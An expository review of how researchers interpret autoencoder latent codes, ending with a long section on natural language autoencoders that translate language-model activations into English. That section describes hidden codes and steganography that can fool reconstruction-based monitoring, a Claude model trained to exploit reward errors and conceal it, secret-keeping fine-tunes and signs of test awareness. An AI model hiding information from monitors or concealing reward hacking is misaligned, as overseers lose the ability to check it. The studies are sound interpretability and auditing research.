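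Condensation is perfect if every set of questions can be answered by fetching exactly as many bits as the joint entropy of the answers. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must roughly correspond to each other. But some relationships have no perfect condensation, such as the two coins with a third variable recording whether they differ. Each answer should need 1 bit, and any two or all three should need 2, but no set of tagged notebooks meets all these conditions. The theory also doesn't account for the effort of decoding, so a notebook with few bits may still be unreadable.

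### Probing the decoder

The network for the line stores the relationship in its decoder, so researchers also need to probe the decoder. In a latent traversal, they change one latent in small steps, keep the others fixed and decode each result. For the line, raising c by 1 always raises x by 1 and y by 2. In the packed code, the next valid value after 211 is 216, which changes the inputs from (3, 2, 3) to (0, 3, 3). The values in between decode to numbers outside the permitted range. As the packed code increases, x₁ runs through its whole range before x₂ rises by 1, then starts again at 0.

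For a continuous decoder, the experimenter can instead measure the slopes of the outputs x and y with respect to the code. On the line, the slope of y divided by the slope of x is 2. For the code that sweeps a square in rows, y is almost constant along each row, while x rises steeply in one row and falls just as steeply in the next. These slopes and the decoder's Lipschitz constant would be the same if the data really lay on that curve, so neither can show whether the data lie on the curve or fill the square.

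Researchers can also try to write the code as a formula. However, instead of a sensible quantity f(x), the network may have learned some function g(f(x)) of it, such as its square or logarithm. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) removes this ambiguity by comparing gradients, which record how fast a quantity changes with each input. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(f(x)) is the gradient of f(x) multiplied by a number, so the two are parallel. The method scales all gradients to length 1 and searches for a short expression whose scaled gradients match those of the latent. On the packed code it should find x₁ + 8x₂ + 64x₃, or a function of it. That formula would show that the code packs the inputs into one number, whereas a formula such as the energy of a pendulum would suggest a physical relationship.

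### Autoencoders tested on known geometry and physics

The clearest tests use data whose underlying variables are already known. In *Processing Simple Geometric Attributes with Autoencoders*, Newson, Gousseau and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder with one latent variable on 3,000 images of centred disks, each 64 by 64 pixels, that varied only in radius. The network reproduced the disks, and latent values between those of a small and a large disk decoded to disks of intermediate size.

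The latent tracked the disk's area rather than its radius. Area is easier to compute because the encoder only has to add up the pixels, and the researchers confirmed that an encoder without nonlinear steps could do this. Since area grows with the square of the radius, a linear probe for the radius would explain about 94 per cent of the radius's variance if the radii are evenly spread. A researcher who expected the latent to represent the radius might attribute the missing 6 per cent to an imperfect network, even though the code represents the area exactly.

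Newson and colleagues also analyzed the decoder. Without biases, multiplying the code by a positive number multiplies the whole output by that number, so the decoder could only make one fixed, blurred shape brighter or dimmer. With biases, it can shift the shape's brightness values up or down and cut them off at zero, which produces disks of different sizes. The network couldn't draw disks larger than any in its training set, so it had learned how to vary size only within the training range. For sizes missing from the training set, the results depended on which penalties the researchers added during training.

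*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to physics with a network called SciNet. It resembles an autoencoder, but its decoder also receives a question about the system, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time, and outputs the answer, so the code needs to contain only the information required to answer such questions.

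They tested it on four simulated systems:

- **Damped pendulum.** Given 50 positions and three latents, the network stored the frequency in one latent and the damping in another, and left the third unused.
- **Colliding particles.** With a single latent, it used the total angular momentum, which the collision conserves.
- **Qubits.** A qubit is the basic unit of quantum information. The prediction error stopped falling at two latents for one qubit and at six for two, which matches the number of parameters in quantum theory. If the measurements supplied were too few to determine the state, the error stayed high at every width.
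- **Planets.** From the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, the network learned two latents that were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

Iten and colleagues define a sufficient code as one from which a smooth decoder can produce every answer. They note that without the smoothness requirement, one latent would always be enough, because it could pack in all the inputs, and this would undermine the counts of latents. Their proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that a smooth map can't fill a space with more dimensions than the one it starts from.

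The researchers supplied some of the structure. The training penalised dependence between latents, and the simulations varied the physical parameters independently, which made it easier for the network to separate those parameters. In the planetary example, the researchers also required the latents to change by a constant amount per time step. The network found the angles seen from the Sun, which meet this requirement because the simulated orbits were circular, while angles seen from Earth do not.

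SciNet had a constant rate of change for the latents built in, whereas *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) let a network learn how the latents change. The two latents were again linear combinations of the angles seen from the Sun, and their learned rates of change were constant. Using one latent gave a much higher error than using two, while three or four gave only slightly lower errors.

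In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues started from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. State variables are quantities that together describe a system completely, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that most programs for discovering equations need someone to supply these variables in advance.

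The researchers first train a network with a fairly wide middle layer to predict the next two frames from two consecutive frames. They then estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring codes, since in d dimensions the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows as rᵈ. Finally, they train a second autoencoder, with that number of latents, to reproduce the first network's codes. Narrowing the first network directly didn't work, because training broke down long before the width reached the intrinsic dimension. The second autoencoder succeeded at that width, so the failure was due to training and not to the pendulum.

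The wide first layer also reduces the risk of underestimating the number of dimensions. A method based on distances between codes can't detect more dimensions than there are latents, so the estimate would have been too low if the first network had packed several variables into one latent. With 64 or more latents, training puts little pressure on the network to do this.

The estimates matched the known answers of two for a single pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. They relied partly on prior knowledge, because the researchers rounded them to the nearest even number, knowing that positions and velocities come in pairs. Flames and the lava lamp have no known answer to compare with.

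To find out what the new variables meant, Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer probe on 30 per cent of the labelled data.

| Code for the single pendulum (two numbers) | Error in angle | Error in angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Second autoencoder | 6° | 43° per second |
| First two principal components of 8,192 latents | 20° | 135° per second |
| First two principal components of 64 latents | 63° | 252° per second |

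A probe this flexible might also decode a tangled code, so the absolute errors are hard to interpret. Comparing the rows is more informative, because the same probe received two numbers in each. Chen and colleagues also fed the networks' predictions back in as input to see how long they stayed realistic. Predictions that passed through the narrow code stayed realistic longest, while those from the wider codes for double pendulums soon faded into plain background. Pixel error was a poor measure of realism, because a plain background had a lower error than a sharp picture of a pendulum in a slightly wrong position.

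*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) keeps the two stages but trains the second autoencoder so that its variables change smoothly over time, and then learns a rule for how they change. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, a tutorial by Café de Miranda, de Lima and Farias (2025), uses an autoencoder to estimate the number of variables from pictures of a pendulum, and then a method called SINDy to find a short equation for the pendulum's motion.

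### Arbitrary coordinates

Chen and colleagues stress that state variables aren't unique. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energy can describe its state just as well as its angle and angular velocity. A network may therefore capture a relationship completely but express it in coordinates a physicist wouldn't choose.

Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that when data comes from two or more independent hidden factors, no method can identify those factors from the data alone, however much data it has. Infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each made by mixing the original ones, produce exactly the same distribution of data with a suitably adjusted decoder.

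The simplest case has two independent factors z₁ and z₂, both with a standard normal distribution. Let

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts u and v back to z₁ and z₂ produces the same data as before. For factors with other distributions, one can convert each to a normal distribution, rotate them and convert them back.

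A linear probe for z₁ explains half of the variance when given only the latent u, and all of it when given both latents. A code whose latents mix the underlying variables can therefore look poor if the experimenter tests one latent at a time. With packing, by contrast, the linear probe fails even when given the whole code.

The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the original factors. Several later papers explicitly assume such structure. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes independent factors, at most one of them normally distributed, and an orthogonality condition on how they generate the data. The limit on normally distributed factors matters because they look the same after any rotation. *DSReg* (2026) shows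 that when the factors are normally distributed, a criterion based on distributions can recover them only up to a rotation. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves that, for certain decoders with binary outputs, the data determine the decoder ever more precisely as the number of outputs grows, apart from a rotation of the latents.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines a strong form of match between a code and the true factors, in which each latent is an invertible function of a single factor, and a weaker one, in which only groups of latents match groups of factors. The disk code has the strong form, since area is an invertible function of radius. The planetary codes mix two angles, so they match the factors only as a group. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns that scores that pair latents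 with factors one by one become unreliable when the numbers of latents and factors differ.

If the true factors are unknown, researchers can train the same network several times from different random weights and compare the codes. Durbha, Goerttler and colleagues did this with ten autoencoders at a time in *Intrinsic Analysis of Learned Representations in Encoder-Decoder Architectures* (2022). For each layer, they measured how much a network's responses differed between each pair of test images, then correlated these differences between networks. Agreement was lowest at the bottleneck and rose again in the decoder, so the networks evidently used different codes to reach similar outputs. Agreement was higher when the bottleneck was wider.

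Rotations and changes of units also cause disagreement, so disagreement alone doesn't indicate packing. *From Core to Detail* (2026) notes that the correlation between two latents drops if one is a curved function of the other, even when both measure the same thing. If one network codes disks by area and another by radius, the squared correlation is again 0.94. The paper instead compares the directions the output moves when a latent changes. This test is stricter, because two latents can agree across a dataset but change a particular image differently.

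A single latent cannot be rotated, so comparing codes across runs is more useful. Suppose one network packs three inputs as x₁ + 8x₂ + 64x₃ and another packs them as 64x₁ + 8x₂ + x₃. Both codes are lossless, but their squared correlation is only 0.002. Two one-latent linear codes for the line always have a squared correlation of 1. Strong agreement across runs would therefore be evidence against packing, unless something such as unequal input variances makes every run put the same input in the leading digits.

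How much a code varies between training runs can depend on the method and the data. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared several kinds of VAE using a score between 0 and 1 for how closely each latent corresponds to a single factor. On a standard set of simple shapes, the β-VAE's score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 when only the random seed changed, and DIP-VAE-II's ranged from 0.096 to 0.314. The standard VAE and two other designs varied little. A well-organised code reported from a single training run may therefore be partly due to the seed.

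## When the code is written in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English text as its latent code, so people can read it without training a probe. Its input is an activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of a language model produces at one token of a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They wanted to find out what a model represents internally but leaves out of its answers.

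### From numbers to text and back

The encoder and the decoder are both modified copies of the language model under study. The encoder receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector replaces one token's usual vector, and it writes four or five short passages about the activation, together called an explanation. It never receives the text that produced the activation. The decoder receives the explanation and estimates the original vector.

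In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation for the end of that line described a humorous verse about a rabbit. The prompt doesn't contain the word "rabbit", but the model then ended the second line with it.

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction, h̄ the mean activation, and E the average over many activations. FVE is R² extended from a single number to a whole vector. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the mean. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is about 55 per cent (√0.3) of an activation's typical distance from the mean.

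An FVE of 0.7 shows that the activations have structure. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, each activation contains 3,584 numbers. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so each token in an explanation can carry at most about 17.2 bits, and 150 tokens can carry at most about 2,600. If the 3,584 numbers were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, any code with an FVE of 0.7 would need at least ½ × 3,584 × log₂(1/0.3), or about 3,100 bits. NLAs for this model have reached 0.7 with explanations of at most 150 tokens, so the numbers must depend on each other or differ greatly in variance. This doesn't show whether the sentences in the explanations are true.

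The decoder learns by ordinary regression to reduce the reconstruction error. Choosing words, like rounding a latent, provides no gradient for training the encoder, so the encoder learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely.

If both networks start as plain copies of the language model, the encoder writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the encoder to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the decoder to do the reverse. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then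 raised it further. A penalty during reinforcement learning kept the encoder's writing close to the style of the warm start.

### Hidden codes and copied text

An explanation can produce low reconstruction error without being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the encoder might develop a hidden code that only the decoder can interpret, or simply copy the original text. Copying would work because the decoder contains the same early layers as the model under study, so it could recompute the activation from the text.

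An image network called CycleGAN had already developed a hidden code in 2017. It learns to translate between two kinds of pictures, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. Its training requires a photograph turned into a map and back to resemble the original, so the map acts as a latent code. A separate network checks that the maps look real.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the recovered photographs contained details missing from the maps, such as small dark features on roofs. The first network had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people could hardly see. A little noise in the map spoiled the recovery. The researchers could also make the second network output a photograph of their choice by adding a suitable faint pattern to a map. This resembles Marron's packing, with the visible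 map in the leading digits of each pixel value and the hidden photograph in the last ones.

Text has no trailing digits in which to hide information, but an encoder could hide it in word choice, word order or punctuation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained early NLAs without a warm start, some produced garbled text while their FVE rose. This did not happen with a warm start, but they still think it likely that enough training would eventually produce a hidden code.

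They did find that explanations sometimes quote sentences from the original text, though not all of it, because the texts are longer than the explanations, which have fewer than 500 tokens. Even a short quotation can be enough for a good score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a version for the open model Qwen3-8B that receives the activations at 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructs the last activation. On average, its explanations copied 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A decoder that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full network reached about 0.8.

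Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect a change in what the words mean. Suppose the encoder swaps "cat" and "dog" in everything it writes, and the decoder swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and any scores based only on them stay the same, but a human reader now gets false information. Similarly, the code for points on a line can be x or 2x, because the decoder can undo the doubling.

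### Rewriting, deleting and editing the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the decoder. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Condensing them to two or three sentences or removing their contradictions lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information.

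The CycleGAN signal was fragile, so a code hidden in exact wording or word order should have failed these tests, but a code that uses false statements consistently could pass. For example, if an encoder always describes dogs as cats, a French translation will contain the same false claim, and the decoder may still be able to use it.

The explanations contain many false claims about the text. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about entities such as people, and 24 per cent of claims about specific details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation wrongly claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal annals. Claims that recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens were more likely to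 be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and repeated points, and checking any conclusion by other methods.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the decoder isn't a reliable test of whether an individual claim is true.

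Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret this ranking as a measure of closeness. True claims about a text usually bring the decoder closest to the right activation, related false claims bring it fairly close, and unrelated ones do not help. They add that if reconstruction rewarded truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, but their rate stayed roughly flat. The deletions covered only claims about the text, so they provide no evidence about claims regarding the model's own processing.

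The researchers also edited an explanation to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In the explanation for the couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the decoder, took the difference between the results, and added a scaled copy of it to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method succeeded about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd or incoherent. Replacing the activation with the decoder's output had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

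In a second case, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became more common than with a random vector of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the answer, so it could not have worked by promoting a particular word, as the mouse edit might have. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

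These results show that the decoder can turn English into changes that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the original explanations were correct, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the model mention a mouse even if it had planned no rhyme. The explanation of the couplet has separate support, because earlier work with other methods found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. For the reward formula, Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may respond to the added vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The internal state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

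### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start relies on Claude's guesses about what another model represents. In a study that Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner changed those guesses to see how much they matter. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their control, which used the usual descriptions, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version.

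First they added the same sentence to every description, the Roman senator Cato's call to destroy Carthage. After the warm start, the encoder reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same for every input gives no information about any of them, and it uses up some of the 150 available tokens.

Next they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into each description, which made the bias harder to separate from the useful content. It disappeared almost as quickly. Carthage appeared in 9 per cent of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end, two explanations in a thousand mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct a bias in the warm start if the bias wastes space.

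In the main experiment, they told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. One text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude traced the art to Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century and invented a list of materials, but it still quoted the last word correctly, as it did for almost every text.

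To assess the trained NLAs, the researchers collected explanations for 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and score each one. They called claims that were true of the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows for certain what the activation represents.

| Warm start | FVE of the decoder on Claude's descriptions | Final FVE of the NLA | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
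|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing its inputs almost as well as the control, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more plausible and the control's much less plausible, but the control still had about ten times as many plausible claims. The small difference in FVE does not reflect this gap.

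Zhang and Turner propose two explanations. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct words. The last passage of a description usually quotes the final token, and earlier experiments had found that removing this passage ruined the reconstruction, while removing the others hardly mattered. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner kept only the last passage of each of Claude's descriptions, and the resulting NLA reached 0.67 after 540 steps. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's results on a different model, where the decoder needed only the last 12 tokens to reach 0.64.

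The false claims may instead vary systematically with the input. If Claude tends to invent different falsehoods for recipes than for sports reports, the decoder can learn which go with which kind of text. A false claim can then carry as many bits as a true one, as in the example of the swapped cats and dogs. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on numbers chosen by another model picks up that model's unrelated preferences, such as a favourite animal.

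Both explanations could be right. The side experiment supports the first, but it doesn't exclude the second, because even the last passage contains false claims about what comes next. Replacing every false claim with one from another text, while keeping the quoted ending unchanged, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The study covers one small, fairly old model and used a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic did for that model. Even its control produced far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. The two teams used different judges and texts, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. Larger models or more data may therefore keep explanations more truthful. A higher FVE doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 scored only about 0.61, lower than both Qwen versions.

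The false start doesn't contradict Anthropic's main results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that the objective doesn't require any connection in meaning between the text and the activation, and they checked their case studies by other means. But they found that explanations became more informative as FVE rose, which might suggest that FVE measures the quality of an explanation. Zhang and Turner's results make it more likely that the two rise together only in NLAs that start from reasonable descriptions. The warm start selects a code that people can interpret, and training for reconstruction then improves that code, but the objective doesn't test whether the code's claims are true.

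### Rewarding true claims

An obvious remedy is to reward the encoder directly for true claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this for Qwen3-8B. They gave a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, the text up to the chosen token, four continuations sampled from the model, and a group of explanations. The judge scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. They added this score to the reconstruction reward, weighted so that it accounted for about half of the variation in the total.

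Applying the reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer. For example, one text announced a university event with gift cards from Cornell and awards for students of Korean. The standard NLA described a presentation by a student organisation promoting Korean language clubs, and wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA with the extra reward made fewer errors but gave less information, describing an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting".

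They had more success when they trained the NLA on reconstruction for 500 steps and then added the accuracy reward for only 50 more. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the explanations became only slightly vaguer. Most other test results held up, but the explanations were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations.

The judge can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. It was instructed not to raise or lower the score for claims about the model's inner state. The reward therefore improves the claims that a reader could already check against the text. It might also make the claims about the inner state more accurate, but the measured improvement doesn't show this.

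Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training on reconstruction can make explanations less useful. They measured how often explanations revealed a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and how well a judge could use them to guess the period when a book was written. Both scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that later training replaces this information with details that help the decoder more.

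### Claims about the model itself

A short description of the text can account for much of an NLA's FVE, so the best evidence that an encoder captures more than the text comes from facts that the text does not contain. In an auditing test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known errors in the reward system and to hide that it did so. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors that had an NLA but no access to the training data that implanted the motive succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

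Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models fine-tuned to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and gave the difference to an NLA encoder. The resulting text revealed the secret word for most of the models. A summary of the input could not have revealed the word, because the word came from the fine-tuning.

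NLAs can also reveal something implicit in the text that the model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text.

Explanations that attribute a belief to the model are harder to verify. Anthropic reports that such explanations showed signs that Claude believed it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became more common when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. The explanations therefore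 reflect some real difference between the situations. Šekrst and Geld object that the results would be the same if the model's state represented only that the prompt looks artificial.

Denamganaï tested whether explanations are accurate enough to distinguish true statements from similar false ones. A language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of a conversation, along with up to eight false versions that changed one or two of its claims. A second language model then tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation. A score of 0 means the explanation helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100 per cent means the second model always chose correctly.

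The explanations scored 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 26 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The same judge scored almost 100 per cent when given the conversation itself. The explanations were much better at showing which of several conversations an activation came from, which requires only the general theme. One would expect this from training that rewards closeness to one activation and does not require the encoder to rule out a similar but false account.

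To check for a private code, Denamganaï also used the NLA decoders as judges, comparing the vectors each decoder produced from the explanation and from each account. For Qwen's explanations, Gemma's decoder did no worse than Qwen's own, so a private code can't explain the low score. For Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own decoder did better by about 12 percentage points when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that Gemma's encoder and decoder do share some conventions. But when the true account was paraphrased, Gemma's decoder did worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï has no explanation for this.

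The last experiment concerned a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint had changed its answer. Denamganaï gave both models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and checked what they answered without it. In the comparison cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have chosen anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, so the difference has to be inferred from the model.

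A linear probe on the activation could partly distinguish them. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 87 per cent for Gemma on one set of questions, where guessing would give 50. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The explanations came from a single position in each prompt, so those for other tokens might have mentioned it. But if such a fact accounts for only a small share of the activations' variance, leaving it out barely lowers the FVE, so training does little to make the encoder include it.
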